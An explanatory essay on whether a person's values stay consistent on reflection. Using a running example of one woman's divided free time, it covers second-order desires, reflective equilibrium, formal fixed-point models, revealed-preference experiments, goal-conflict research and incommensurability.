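# Are human values consistent on reflection? Conflict within a person and the definition of extrapolated preferences

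## What it means for values to be consistent on reflection

People's values sometimes conflict. Moral philosophers have long asked whether a person who examined her values by her own standards would keep them all or want to change some. The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Decision theorists also study it, using exact standards for when a set of choices is consistent, and psychologists have measured how far people meet those standards. The question matters to anyone who defines a person's good by her extrapolated preferences, meaning what she would prefer after a specified improvement in her knowledge, reasoning or reflection. If her values would still conflict after she examined them, or if she would reach different values each time, the definition may identify nothing as her good, or too many things.

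Marian will be our example throughout. After work, sleep and chores, she has 100 free hours a month. She cares about her family, plays the viola and helps to run a food bank. She spends about 50 hours on her family, 30 on the viola and 20 on the food bank, and would gladly give more to each.

### Values, preferences and coherence

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and gives weight to when choosing. Marian's values include her family, her music and her charity work. Her car is not one of them if she wants it only to get to rehearsals. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, all things considered. For example, Marian would rather play in a concert this Saturday than sort tins for her charity. Most preferences depend on several values.

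Preferences are coherent when they fit one ordering, without cycles or reversals. Marian would have a cycle if she ranked the concert above the food bank, the food bank above lunch with her sister, and the lunch above the concert. She would have a reversal if she ranked the concert first when a friend described the evening one way and last when he described it another way. Coherence concerns only how rankings fit together, so a man who ranks cruelty above everything else and never wavers has coherent preferences.

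A person's values are reflectively consistent if that person, examining them by their own standards, would not want to change them. This examination includes the standards themselves. If Marian believes that a good life needs balance, she may judge her month by that belief and also ask whether to keep holding it. The definition depends on what a person would want if they examined their values, so someone who has never done so may still have reflectively consistent values. People with reflectively consistent values can still be frustrated. Marian can wish the month were longer without wishing she cared less about the viola.

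Consistency on reflection is also different from constancy over time. Before her daughter was born, Marian put music first, and she would have stood by that ranking if pressed. Now she puts her family first and would stand by that. The birth changed her ranking, and reflection had little to do with it. Her values may have been consistent on reflection both before and after the change.

### Desires about desires

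A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* argued that the structure of such desires separates persons from other creatures. Frankfurt used the word "will" for the desire that moves someone to act. A person may want to have a desire without wanting it to be his will. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt called wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition, and he thought such volitions were essential to being a person.

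Frankfurt's best-known illustration compares two people with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He sides with abstaining and struggles against the craving, but loses every time. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same two desires and reason skilfully about how to get his next dose, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt added a willing addict, who sides with the craving. According to the teaching text *Frankfurt's Theory*, the willing addict would do whatever was necessary to restore his craving if it began to fade. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that this addict acts freely and is morally responsible for taking the drug, although he lacks free will. He approves of his craving, but his approval does not sustain it.

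Endorsing the desire that wins does not require getting rid of the one that loses. Greenspan makes the point with an addicted smoker: not wanting the desire to smoke to move her is different from not wanting to have it, and readers of Frankfurt often confuse the two. Marian can want her love of the viola to lose to her daughter's birthday party without wanting to love the viola any less. (Frankfurt's later ideal of wholeheartedness, a will without division, asks for more.)

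A person's second-order desires can back her values without making them reflectively consistent, because second-order desires are also desires, and she may reject them on examination. A man brought up to despise idleness may want his ambition to rule him, then decide on reflection that the contempt was his father's and that he has no use for it. Appealing to third-order desires raises the same problem, and so on without end. The philosopher Gary Watson tried to stop this regress by separating what a person values from what she merely desires. On his account, people mostly ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and seldom ask which of their desires should win. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objected that this only moves the regress. Unless there is some reason to think that people evaluate themselves correctly, one can ask why a value should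 be final, just as one can with a desire. Reflective consistency avoids the regress by treating no level as final. Everything the person cares about is open to question at once, by standards drawn from among those same things.

This has the drawback that a wanton's values pass the examination by default. He has no standards for his own desires, so he has no basis for finding fault with them. In lectures given decades after his essay, Frankfurt (2005) held that taking ourselves seriously means refusing to accept ourselves "just as we come". Reflective consistency is an achievement only for a person who does refuse.

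Any of the four properties can occur without the other three:

- Coherence alone: a man took up online poker last spring. He now puts poker before work and work before his friends, and no offer catches him in a cycle. He wishes that the desire to play did not move him, his own standards condemn it, and a year ago he ranked the same three things the other way round.
- Second-order endorsement alone: a trainee lawyer wants ambition to move him, and it does. He would take a post in London over one in Paris for the pay, Paris over Madrid for the rank, and Madrid over London for the hours. Last year he wanted to be an idler. He believes that nobody should copy his aims from an elder brother, and a close look would show him that he has done just that.
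- Constancy alone: a clerk has had the same attachments for thirty years. On any Sunday he would leave his fishing to visit his mother, leave his mother for the football, and leave the football to go fishing. He wishes that football had no hold on him, and an hour's honest thought would make him want to put his mother first.
- Reflective consistency alone: a pianist would leave her practice for friends, her friends for a film, and the film for her practice. Her tastes drift from year to year, and she has never asked which of these desires she wants to win. If she did examine all this she would leave it alone, because she likes to follow her fancy and sees no harm in going round in circles.

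### Reflective equilibrium

In 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls set out the best-known account of how a person might examine her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her considered judgements, made when she is well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, continuing until the two fit, a state called reflective equilibrium.

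Marian judges that she may spend Saturday at a concert although the food bank is short of volunteers. She also accepts the principle that one should prevent serious hunger whenever the cost to oneself is small. These views are in tension. She might decide that missing a concert is no small cost, limit the principle to emergencies, or give up the concert. To reach a narrow equilibrium, she would only make her initial opinions consistent. To reach a wide equilibrium, the kind Rawls favoured, she would also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant psychology or economics. She could revise any judgement in the process, since Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points".

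Reflective equilibrium and reflective consistency are closely related, but a principle can fit someone's judgements without her being content with them. Rawls observed that she might want to change her judgements after seeing the principle spelled out, even if it matched them perfectly. Suppose Marian discovered that one rule explained all her choices about whom to help, and that the rule was "help people who remind me of my mother". She would want to be rid of the rule even though it fit all her choices.

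### Reflection as a function

Let v stand for everything a person values at a given moment, including her standards for revising her values. Let R be a procedure of reflection that takes v and returns a revised set, R(v). Her values are reflectively consistent, relative to that procedure, when R(v) = v, meaning that reflection leaves them unchanged. Mathematicians call such a v a fixed point of R.

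For simplicity, let x, the number of hours a month Marian thinks the food bank deserves, represent her values. Each row of the table gives a different rule for how one round of reflection changes x and shows the results of three rounds from two starting values.

| Rule for one round | From 20 hours | From 50 hours | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(x) = 20 + x/2 | 30, 35, 37.5 … | 45, 42.5, 41.25 … | 40 |
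| R(x) = 5 + x/2 if x is under 30; 30 + x/2 otherwise | 15, 12.5, 11.25 … | 55, 57.5, 58.75 … | 10 and 60 |
| R(x) = 0.99x + 0.8 | 20.6, 21.2, 21.8 … | 50.3, 50.6, 50.9 … | 80 |
| R(x) = 80 − x, for x from 0 to 80 | 60, 20, 60 … | 30, 50, 30 … | 40 |

With the first rule, Marian approaches 40 hours wherever she starts. This is a good result for anyone who hopes that reflection will reveal what a person wants, because neither her present mood nor her upbringing affects where she ends up.

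Under the second rule, where Marian ends depends on where she starts. If she already gives the food bank 30 hours or more, she is persuaded by the arguments for doing more and ends near 60. If she starts lower, she finds the same arguments extreme and ends near 10. She would be content to stay at either point. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, described the same structure in a machine able to rewrite itself. Such a machine would keep whichever property it started with, X or X′, and would have no reason to switch. Rawls conceded that even one person might have no unique equilibrium and that the course of the reflection might affect where it ended.

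The third rule has a fixed point, 80 hours, but Marian can't reach it. Each round closes one hundredth of the remaining gap, so at one round a year she would need 69 years to get from 20 hours to 50, which is only halfway. Wide reflective equilibrium is somewhat similar. It requires considering every relevant principle and argument, but new arguments keep appearing, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish.

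In the fourth case, Marian switches back and forth forever. At 20 hours she feels selfish and decides on 60. At 60 she feels she is neglecting her daughter and goes back to 20. She would stay at 40, but only if she started there.

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of Rawls's method that a computer can run. An agent in the model has a set of commitments, which are sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The two are scored together by a weighted sum of how well the theory accounts for the commitments (weight 0.35), how much it implies relative to its number of principles (0.55), and how faithful the commitments remain to those she started with (0.10). The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats until neither step changes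 anything. She always stops eventually, because no step can lower the score and there are only finitely many states.

The proof rules out cycles by assuming that the agent applies the same standard in every round. Marian's cycle requires a standard that changes, because she judges with one conscience at 20 hours and another at 60. Even with a fixed standard, reflection in the model can lead to more than one result. In one worked case, the agent starts with five judgements and chooses between two incompatible principles. Each principle implies three of the judgements, though not the same three, and contradicts one other. The two solutions tie for the top score, and the agent adopts one at random. The same v can therefore lead to either result, so strictly speaking R is no longer a function.

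The model's agents reached a best-scoring state in 95 per cent of runs from 500 random starting points, and in three quarters of those runs the theory implied exactly the agent's commitments. These were small problems with seven sentences and their negations. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* later tested four versions of the model and found that this complete match was rather rare among the end states and that no version did well across all set-ups. The simulations therefore give little reason to expect a tidy, unique result from a person with thousands of opinions.

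Reaching a fixed point also doesn't show that a person's values are good. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that reflection stops when a morality approves of itself, regardless of where the person began. Mistakes along the way tend to persist. His example is someone trying to balance the preservation of human cultures against individual freedom. This is difficult, and dropping one of the two values would make it easier. She would be unlikely to take that value up again, because she would no longer care about it. Similarly, if Marian stopped caring about music during a tired month, her remaining values might fit together better than before. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the extreme case of an agent that values only paperclips and wants every successor to do the same.

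Dropping something is not always a loss, however. One reader of Armstrong's essay mentioned a person who believes in one set of duties towards people of one race and another set towards everyone else. Erasing that distinction makes the person's morality simpler, and hardly anyone would want it back. Another reader described a series of changes, each an improvement on the last, that leaves a person worse off when she compares the end directly with the start. Both examples suggest checking changes against the starting values. The faithfulness term in the formal model does this, but it carries only a tenth of the total weight.

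### Four kinds of disorder

So far the input to R has been a definite set of values, but actual people's values are less definite. Armstrong (2018) distinguished four ways in which they fall short of this in *Defining the ways human values are messy*.

He calls values contradictory when someone holds firm opinions that conflict, such as loyalty to family against concern for everyone alike, or the enjoyment of food against the wish to be thin. Marian has the first of these whenever her brother asks for money that she had promised to the food bank. (Armstrong's word is broad. In a stricter sense a contradiction is a clash that no amount of time or money would remove, and her brother's request may not be one.)

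Values are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and the answer depends on the wording. For example, people judge a medical programme differently depending on whether its description counts lives saved or deaths. Marian has never considered whether it would be good or horrifying for software to make a recording of her playing after her death, and her first answer would depend largely on how a friend asked. In Armstrong's view, underdefined values become contradictory as the competing opinions grow stronger, with no sharp border between the two.

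Changeable values shift over time, often predictably, under social pressure, a new role in life or new information, as Marian's did when she turned towards her family after the birth. Armstrong suspects that people fail to notice most of these shifts. Manipulable values are changeable values viewed from the perspective of someone who wants to change them, such as a fund-raiser who knows that one photograph of one child will get Marian to sign up for ten more hours.

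A reader of the essay objected that little of this is really disorder. Wanting food and wanting to be thin are two parts of one overall preference, and weighing them is no more confused than weighing price against quality. A man who valued food above his figure and changed his ranking after falling ill has learned something, as any rational person would. The reader blamed poor foresight for underdefined and manipulable values, arguing that people's preference between two futures would become far firmer if they could live in each for a while. Armstrong answered that people's values also change under social pressure, not only through sensible adjustment to circumstances. The reader has the stronger argument on the first point, because competing desires can both belong to an orderly set of preferences. His other arguments establish less. Foresight would help Marian with the fund-raiser, but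 it would not give her a view about the recording if she had none for the experience to confirm.

The four kinds affect R differently. When values are contradictory, R has to resolve the conflict. When they are underdefined, the result depends on the order and phrasing of the questions as well as on v, and training may not fix this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in work cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that order and framing also swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Changeable values may shift before reflection ends, and if values are manipulable, someone else may have chosen the v that reflection starts from.

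### Whether the result describes the values a person has now

Suppose Marian completes the procedure and arrives at R(v). Philosophers and amateurs alike disagree about whether she has discovered what she valued all along or replaced her values with different ones.

On one view, reflection corrects what a person reports about their preferences without changing the underlying preferences. For example, a man may say with conviction that killing is never permissible, then allow an exception when asked about self-defence. His preferences stayed the same, but his first answer was a stock phrase he had not checked against cases. Some who hold this view add that enough reflection will in practice always produce a single consistent set of preferences.

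Opponents reply that getting an output from a reflection procedure proves nothing about the preferences that went into it. The original preferences remain just as real and just as inconsistent, however they are transformed. Some opponents have also gone through the procedure themselves and ended up with preferences that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which a person's choices among gambles can be described as maximising a single quantity. A defender may say that they have not reflected enough, but unless the defender specifies in advance how much reflection is enough, no experience could count against the defender's view.

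The dispute seems easier to resolve if we ask what the person would have said earlier. If someone had put the self-defence case to the man a week before, he would have given the same answer, so the exception was good evidence about the values he had then. The moral convert in Michael DePaul's account of reflective equilibrium, by contrast, comes to accept the outlook of a Marx or a Nietzsche, and his new beliefs break with his old ones. He would have answered the particular cases the other way a week before, so his new opinions are a poor guide to his former ones. Most reflection probably both reveals values a person already had and changes them. When Marian decides that the food bank deserves 40 hours, part of that judgement may have been implicit in how she already treated strangers, and part may be new.

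R(v) can have authority over her choices even where it does not describe her present values. She may have a meta-preference, a preference about how her own preferences should be formed, changed or reconciled. If it is that her choices should follow whatever she would conclude after careful thought, then her present values give R(v) its authority, including the parts she would now find surprising. If she has no such preference, R(v) is a forecast of what she would come to think, which she may or may not care about.

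## Values that compete for money and time without contradicting each other

Marian runs short of time every month, so she gives each of her three values less than she would if she didn't hold the other two. A person with perfectly coherent preferences would also run short of time, and would feel just as torn on a free Saturday. Marian's shortage is therefore not evidence of an inner conflict that reflection could resolve.

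Values compete when they clash only because money or time is limited, whereas contradictory values would clash however much of either a person had. When Marian's brother asks for the £200 she had promised to the food bank, his request competes with her promise, because another £200 would satisfy both. But her beliefs that family comes first and that everyone's need counts the same contradict each other, so they would still clash after she had paid both.

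### Dividing a hundred hours

Let x, y and z be the hours a month that Marian gives to her family, the viola and the food bank, and suppose she ranks months by the score

U = 0.5 ln x + 0.3 ln y + 0.2 ln z,

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as the hours increase. Economists call such a formula a utility function. It gives every possible month a number, and she prefers months with higher numbers. Since numbers can't go round in a circle, neither can her preferences.

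If Marian spends x hours with her family, one more hour adds about 0.5/x to the score. An extra hour adds about 0.3/y for the viola and 0.2/z for the food bank, where y and z are the hours she already spends on each. She does best when these three amounts are equal, because otherwise she could gain by moving time from one use to another. With 100 hours to spend, they are equal when she gives 50 to her family, 30 to the viola and 20 to the food bank, and an extra hour of any of them then adds about 0.01. If she moved one hour from her family to the food bank, she would lose 0.0101 and gain 0.0098.

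Now suppose her quartet moves to a hall so far away that she travels an hour for every hour she plays. She still spends 30 hours on music, but plays for only 15 of them. Each hour she spends gives her half as much playing as before, but because she plays less, each hour of playing is worth twice as much to her, and the two effects cancel. A friend who counted only the hours she played might think she had lost interest.

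If the score is instead linear, U = 0.5x + 0.3y + 0.2z, an hour with her family is always worth 0.5 and an hour of music always 0.3, so she gives her family all 100 hours. She still values the viola, and would gladly take an extra hour of playing if it took no time from her family. If each useful hour with her family came to require two hours of her time, family time would be worth only 0.25 per hour spent, and she would switch the entire month to the viola. The same formula produces both choices, even though the switch would look fickle.

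The two formulas use the same weights. Whether a lesser value gets anything depends on how fast the returns to the greater one diminish. The logarithm is an extreme case, because it makes the first few minutes of any activity so valuable that Marian never drops one entirely. A milder formula adds 10 to each number of hours before taking the logarithm. With 100 hours, she then gives the food bank 16. With 20 hours, she gives her family 15, the viola 5 and the food bank nothing, and with fewer than about 7 hours she sees only her family. The months after her daughter's birth may have been like that. Anyone who inferred her values from how she spent those months would have left out the food bank, though she cared about it throughout.

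### More hours, and choices that cannot be divided

If Marian's free time doubled to 200 hours, the original formula would give 100 to her family, 60 to the viola and 40 to the food bank. An extra hour would be worth half as much as before. Her values would compete less, but they would still compete, because a logarithm never levels off and she would always want more time for each.

Extra time doesn't have to be divided among the values in the old proportions. Perhaps Marian cares about how many people she helps feed at the food bank, and her twentieth hour there feeds as many as her first. Then the linear function 0.01z describes that value better than 0.2 ln z. With 100 hours, the new formula gives the same split of 50, 30 and 20 as the old one. With 200 hours, she would still spend 50 on her family and 30 on the viola, and give the remaining 120 to the food bank.

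| Formula for U | Free hours | Family | Viola | Food bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ln x + 0.3 ln y + 0.2 ln z | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| The same, with music at double cost | 100 | 50 | 30 (15 useful) | 20 |
| The same, with music at normal cost | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5x + 0.3y + 0.2z | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 ln(x + 10) + 0.3 ln(y + 10) + 0.2 ln(z + 10) | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| The same | 100 | 55 | 29 | 16 |
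| 0.5 ln x + 0.3 ln y + 0.01z | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| The same | 200 | 50 | 30 | 120 |

Two people could divide their time in the same way each month and still want to use extra time quite differently. This makes it hard to infer a person's extrapolated preferences from her present behaviour. How she divides her time shows how much she values one more hour of each activity now, but is weak evidence of what she would do with far more time or money.

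In many important choices, a person can't take part of each option. Suppose an orchestra in another city offers Marian a post that would leave her 20 hours a month for her family, 75 for playing and 5 for charity work. By the original formula, her present life scores 3.58 and the new one 3.12, so she stays. If both lives came with twice the hours, each score would rise by 0.69 and she would still stay. The extra time would let her do more of everything in the life she chose, but she would still have to give up the other one.

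The clash between the two lives seems better described as competition for a resource that nobody can supply than as a contradiction. If Marian had a second working life, she could both take the post and stay at home, and she would have no reason to give up either wish. Smaller indivisible choices are easier because they recur. She can't be at a concert and at the food bank on the same Saturday, but she can alternate between them.

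All this assumes that Marian can say how much music would make up for a lost evening with her daughter. If no such amount exists, this kind of formula doesn't describe her.

### Testing choices for coherence

Economists can test whether a utility function could have produced a person's choices by offering her several budgets with different prices and comparing what she picks. Option A is directly revealed preferred to option B if she chose A when she could have afforded B, and indirectly revealed preferred if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if A is revealed preferred to B in either way, she never chooses B when A would have cost less than her whole budget. When budgets are linear, meaning each good has a fixed price per unit, choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have generated them.

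Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the test to generosity. They asked 176 volunteers from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous subject. Each problem involved 40 to 100 tokens. A token was worth one to four points, often more to one person than to the other, and a point was worth ten cents. Most subjects faced eight problems, and the 34 in the last session faced eleven. The experimenters then drew one of each subject's problems at random and paid out the money as the subject had divided it.

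A hypothetical player, Marian, shows how someone could fail. She has 60 tokens, each worth two points to her if she keeps it or one point to her partner if she passes it on. She keeps 10, which gives her 20 points and her partner 50. In a second problem she also has 60 tokens, but each is worth one point to her or two to her partner. She keeps 50, which gives her 50 points and her partner 20. In each problem, she could have produced the outcome she chose in the other using 45 tokens, with 15 left over. No ranking of outcomes in which more points are better, for her or for her partner, can explain both choices.

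Andreoni and Miller found that 18 of their 176 subjects violated at least one of the revealed-preference axioms they checked. For 14 of the 18, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. Economists measure how serious a violation is by calculating how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove it. A score of 1 on this index means that no real shrinking is necessary. Marian would score 0.75, since the rejected outcomes cost 45 of her 60 tokens. Only three subjects scored below the usual threshold of 0.95, the lowest at 0.83, so Andreoni and Miller concluded that over 98 per cent of their subjects had chosen consistently.

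Subjects choosing at random would usually have failed the test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 such subjects, 78 per cent violated the axioms on the eight budgets and 95 per cent did on the eleven budgets. A better reason to think the test was too easy is that 40 of the real subjects kept everything in every problem. They could hardly contradict themselves, since they acted on only one value in this task. Without them, the serious violators are 3 of 136, or about 2 per cent, so the result still holds.

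Those who did share were consistent in different ways. Twenty-five subjects always gave both people equal amounts. Eleven gave each token to whoever would get more from it, so they kept everything at some prices and gave everything away at others, much as Marian would with her linear formula. The remaining 100 fell in between. On average, subjects gave away 23 per cent of the money when a token was worth the same to both people. Eckel (2021) reviewed the experiment and its influence in *Giving according to GARP* and found that people's giving responds to its price and to the sum available much as their purchases do.

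In an extra task, the 34 subjects in the last session chose the value of tokens that were already divided between themselves and another person, so a lower value left both with less money. Eight subjects lowered the value at least once, mostly when the other person would receive more than they would. The choices of four of the eight fitted well-behaved preferences, including a dislike of receiving less than the other person, but those of the other four did not.

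The 98 per cent figure comes from choices between two goods, money for oneself and money for a stranger. Andreoni and Miller also summarise tests with more goods, and people did worse in some of them. Sippel offered subjects eight goods, ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, and most violated the axiom. Mattei, with eight goods and 20 budgets, found violations in 30 to 50 per cent of subjects, compared with about 10 per cent in the giving experiment, counting minor slips. Cox found support for coherent choice among three goods, but half of random choosers would have passed his test. More goods and budgets give people more chances to slip, and counting violators ignores how badly they slipped. Even so, we can't assume that a person who divides tokens coherently would be equally coherent about her family, work, health and friends together.

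The test also cannot distinguish values that compete from values that contradict each other. For example, a man may want both to treat his friends as equals and to dominate them. No amount of time or money would let him do both with the same friend, but if he always chooses to dominate, his choices fit a single ordering and he passes the test. Researchers have to ask people what they are trying to achieve to find contradictions like this.

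### Goals that clash over resources and goals that clash in themselves

Emmons and King (1988), in *Conflict among personal strivings*, asked 88 undergraduates across two studies to list 15 personal strivings each and rate whether success in one would help or harm another, from −2 (very harmful) to +2 (very helpful). One example of conflict from this work is between the wish for equal relationships and the wish to dominate. But the question covered any kind of harm, so a student whose studies left no time for her boyfriend could give the same rating as a man who had both of those wishes.

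In *Interference and Facilitation Among Personal Goals*, Riediger and Freund (2004) pointed out another weakness of the scale. Two goals can help and hinder each other at once. When Marian teaches her daughter the viola, she serves both her family and her music, but her rehearsals take evenings from her family. She might well rate the pair at zero, the same rating someone would give two unrelated goals.

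Riediger and Freund measured how much people's goals helped each other separately from how much they hindered each other, and distinguished two causes of hindrance. In their first study, 111 adults in Berlin each named four important goals. For each pair of goals, in both directions, they rated how often one goal took time, energy or money they would have liked to give to the other, and how often they did something for one goal that was incompatible with the other. A second study asked the same questions of 145 people who had just started to exercise, 81 of whom went on to keep diaries for nine days.

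People who reported more clashes over resources also reported more incompatibility. In the first study, incompatibility correlated at 0.68 with shortage of time, 0.61 with shortage of energy and 0.48 with shortage of money. A statistical analysis put all four forms of hindrance in one group and the two forms of help in another, so Riediger and Freund averaged the four hindrance ratings into a single score.

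The wording of the question is a simpler explanation for the correlations than the idea that competition and contradiction are the same thing in ordinary life. Respondents were asked about incompatible actions. Spending Saturday at the office is incompatible with spending it at the zoo with one's children, but a second Saturday would solve the problem. Many "incompatible" answers may therefore have been about scarcity. Even at the highest correlation, the two measures also share less than half of their variation.

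Hindrance between goals was associated with lower well-being in all three studies. People who reported more of it also reported more negative feelings, with standardised coefficients of 0.43 in the first study, 0.25 in the second and 0.41 in the diaries (0 means no relation and 1 a very strong one). Hindrance did not predict how much people did to pursue their goals, but help between goals did. In the fourth and fifth months of the second study, people whose exercise fitted in well with their other goals exercised more often.

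Few researchers have tried to study contradiction separately from competition for resources. Gorges and Grund (2017), in *Aiming at a Moving Target*, reviewed 35 studies published between 1985 and 2015. Their terms "resource" and "inherent" goal conflict roughly match the distinction made here. Most of the studies did not specify which kind they were measuring, and only five explicitly addressed inherent conflict.

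Some of those five studies concern scarcity, by the definition used here. One was about the conflict between saving money and spending it, but a person with a larger income can do more of both. Another was about people who wanted to drink but not to drive drunk, and money for a taxi would solve their problem. A better example in the review of a conflict that scarcity doesn't cause is the manager who tries to be a friend to his staff while also judging their performance. Extra hours would not help him, because the friendship makes it harder to judge fairly.

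The review also describes an experiment by Freitas and colleagues, who led some people to state their goals more concretely than others. Those with the more concrete goals reported more conflict. We would expect this if most conflicts between goals are competition for money or time. Being a good friend and doing well at work are compatible as general aims, but they conflict when a party and a deadline fall on the same evening.

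There is only indirect evidence on whether contradiction hurts people more than competition does. *Goal conflict and well-being* (Kelly, Mansell and Wood, 2015) reviewed research on clashes between goals and on ambivalence, meaning mixed feelings about a single goal, and found stronger evidence of harm for ambivalence. A person who both wants and doesn't want to marry has a problem that money is unlikely to solve, so the finding suggests that contradiction is more painful. But ambivalence may also come from fear or from not knowing what marriage would be like, and the review did not compare competition with contradiction directly.

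The direction of causation is also unclear. In a later survey of more than 200 young adults, ambivalence and conflict between goals were both associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted that the symptoms would get worse over the following month, according to Neuroscience News' *Goal Conflict Linked to Psychological Distress*. Low mood may make people see more conflict among their goals. A 2017 meta-analysis by Gray and colleagues pooled earlier results, but few of the studies had comparable designs, which Gorges and Grund attribute to researchers defining conflict inconsistently.

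### A measure of inner conflict

If some value systems contain more conflict than others, perhaps one could measure the conflict and favour the systems with less. Phil Goetz proposed something like this while arguing against the idea that a future AI should act on the average of many people's values. He wanted to show that averaging makes a value system worse.

Goetz treated a person's values as points in a network. Each value i has a strength vᵢ between 0 and 1, which shows how firmly the person holds it. Each pair of values has a weight wᵢⱼ between −1 and 1, which shows how far the two recommend the same behaviour. The circumstances in which the person lives fix the weights. The internal conflict of the whole system is then

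IC = −Σ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs. Two strong values that usually recommend the same thing lower the total, and two that usually pull apart raise it.

Goetz's example has three values, A, B and C. B agrees fully with each of the others (weights of 1), while A and C oppose each other (a weight of −1). One person holds A and B at full strength and C not at all, and another holds B and C at full strength and A not at all. Each has a conflict of −1. Their average has A at ½, B at 1 and C at ½, so its conflict is −(½ + ½ − ¼) = −0.75. This is more conflict than either person had, because the average includes both A and C, which neither person held together. Goetz argued more generally that an averaged system has, in expectation, as much conflict as one assembled by taking each value from a person chosen at random. Averaging therefore undoes any reduction in conflict that people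 have made among their own values.

Goetz favored less conflict by this measure because he preferred a value system that seldom contradicted itself. He added that an agent whose values are full of conflict would waver between courses of action and be hard for its designer to debug. As evidence that people do reduce their conflicts, he pointed out that opinions cluster, and that vegetarians, for example, seldom oppose welfare. He conceded that political parties might produce such clusters even if nobody tried to be consistent.

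In the discussion that followed, a sceptic applied the measure to buying bread. A shopper prefers larger loaves and cheaper loaves, but larger loaves usually cost more, so she has to trade size against price. The sceptic asked whether she should start to prefer small loaves or expensive ones.

Suppose a shopper prefers larger loaves and lower prices, holds both preferences at full strength, and the weight between them is −1. Her internal conflict is 1. If she stopped caring about size, it would fall to 0. If she came to enjoy paying more, her preferences would agree on every loaf in the shop and her conflict would fall to −1, the best possible score. Yet her original preferences needed no correction. Suppose an extra 100 grams of bread is worth 25p to her, and the shop sells 400 grams for £1.20, 800 grams for £2.00 and 1,200 grams for £3.20. The middle loaf costs exactly what it is worth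 to her and the others each cost 20p more than they are worth, so she buys the middle one. She can rank any set of loaves by worth minus price without a cycle or a reversal.

The measure handles Marian's case no better. If her three values have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weight between each pair is −0.5 because an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the others, her conflict score is 0.155. Without the food bank it would be 0.075, and with only her family left it would be 0, the same as for a person who values nothing. If the quartet found a hall next door to her house, the weights would move towards zero and her score would fall, even though her values hadn't changed. The score therefore reflects the demands on her time as well as how well her values fit together.

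The score also depends on how one lists the values. If Marian's love of her daughter counts as one value, it adds nothing by itself. The total falls if one instead lists separate wishes for her daughter's health and happiness, since the two nearly always agree. Marian would then score as more harmonious only because her values were described in more detail.

Other people in the discussion tried to help the shopper by asking why she wanted a large loaf. If she wants more sandwiches, she can cut thinner slices. If she wants fewer trips to the shop, she can buy six of the cheapest loaves and freeze five. Both solutions change what she does without changing her values. Goetz accepted that people should not routinely solve their problems by changing their values when they could change their surroundings. He also said he was claiming only that more conflict is worse, not that a person could or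 should get rid of it all.

He defended the measure by distinguishing trade-offs from conflicts. Weighing size against price, he said, was a matter of finding the best combination, which he would not call resolving a conflict. He had in mind someone who tries to be both a soldier and a Christian who loves his enemies. Moral rules often take the form "never do this", so they do not trade off smoothly as size and price do, and reasoning from them can lead in circles. His critic suspected him of retreating from simple cases, where the claim looked wrong, to cases too complicated for anyone to check.

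Goetz is right that the soldier's case differs from the shopper's. A rule never to strike back and a duty to fire on command require opposite actions from the same man at the same moment. But Goetz's formula doesn't reflect this difference. With both values at full strength and a weight of −1, it gives the soldier a conflict of 1, the same as the shopper's.

One could repair the measure by using the weights people would have if their resources were unlimited. The shopper presumably likes cheap bread because she has other uses for her money. With unlimited money, she would give price a weight of 0, so her measured conflict would also be 0, while the soldier's would still be 1 however rich he became.

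## Whether a person's values share a common scale

The formula that divided Marian's month into 50, 30 and 20 hours sets an exchange rate between her values. If she had spent 60 hours with her family and only 20 on the viola, another hour of playing would add 0.015 to her score and another hour with her family about 0.0083, so she would give up as much as 1.8 hours of family time for one more hour of music. The rate changes with her hours, but the formula always gives one. Few people could state their own rate. They may have one without knowing it, or they may not have one at all.

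### Senses in which values lack a common measure

Philosophers call values incommensurable when they lack a common measure. The term comes from Greek mathematics. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no unit, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. Some philosophers likewise use the word for things that one can rank without being able to say how far apart they are, while others use it only for things that cannot be ranked at all.

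The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) quotes Joseph Raz's definition, on which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not of equal value. David Wiggins applied the word to values, such as liberty and equality, rather than to particular options. He called two values incommensurable if there is no general way to trade them off across all the situations where both matter.

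Henry Richardson distinguished strong from weak commensurability. Strong commensurability holds that one common value can be used to rank the options in every conflict. Weak commensurability holds only that each conflict has some value that can be used to rank its options, and this value may differ between conflicts. For example, Marian might settle one clash between a rehearsal and her sister's visit by asking what she had promised, and the next by asking who would be more disappointed. A more radical view denies both claims and holds that in some conflicts no true ranking exists.

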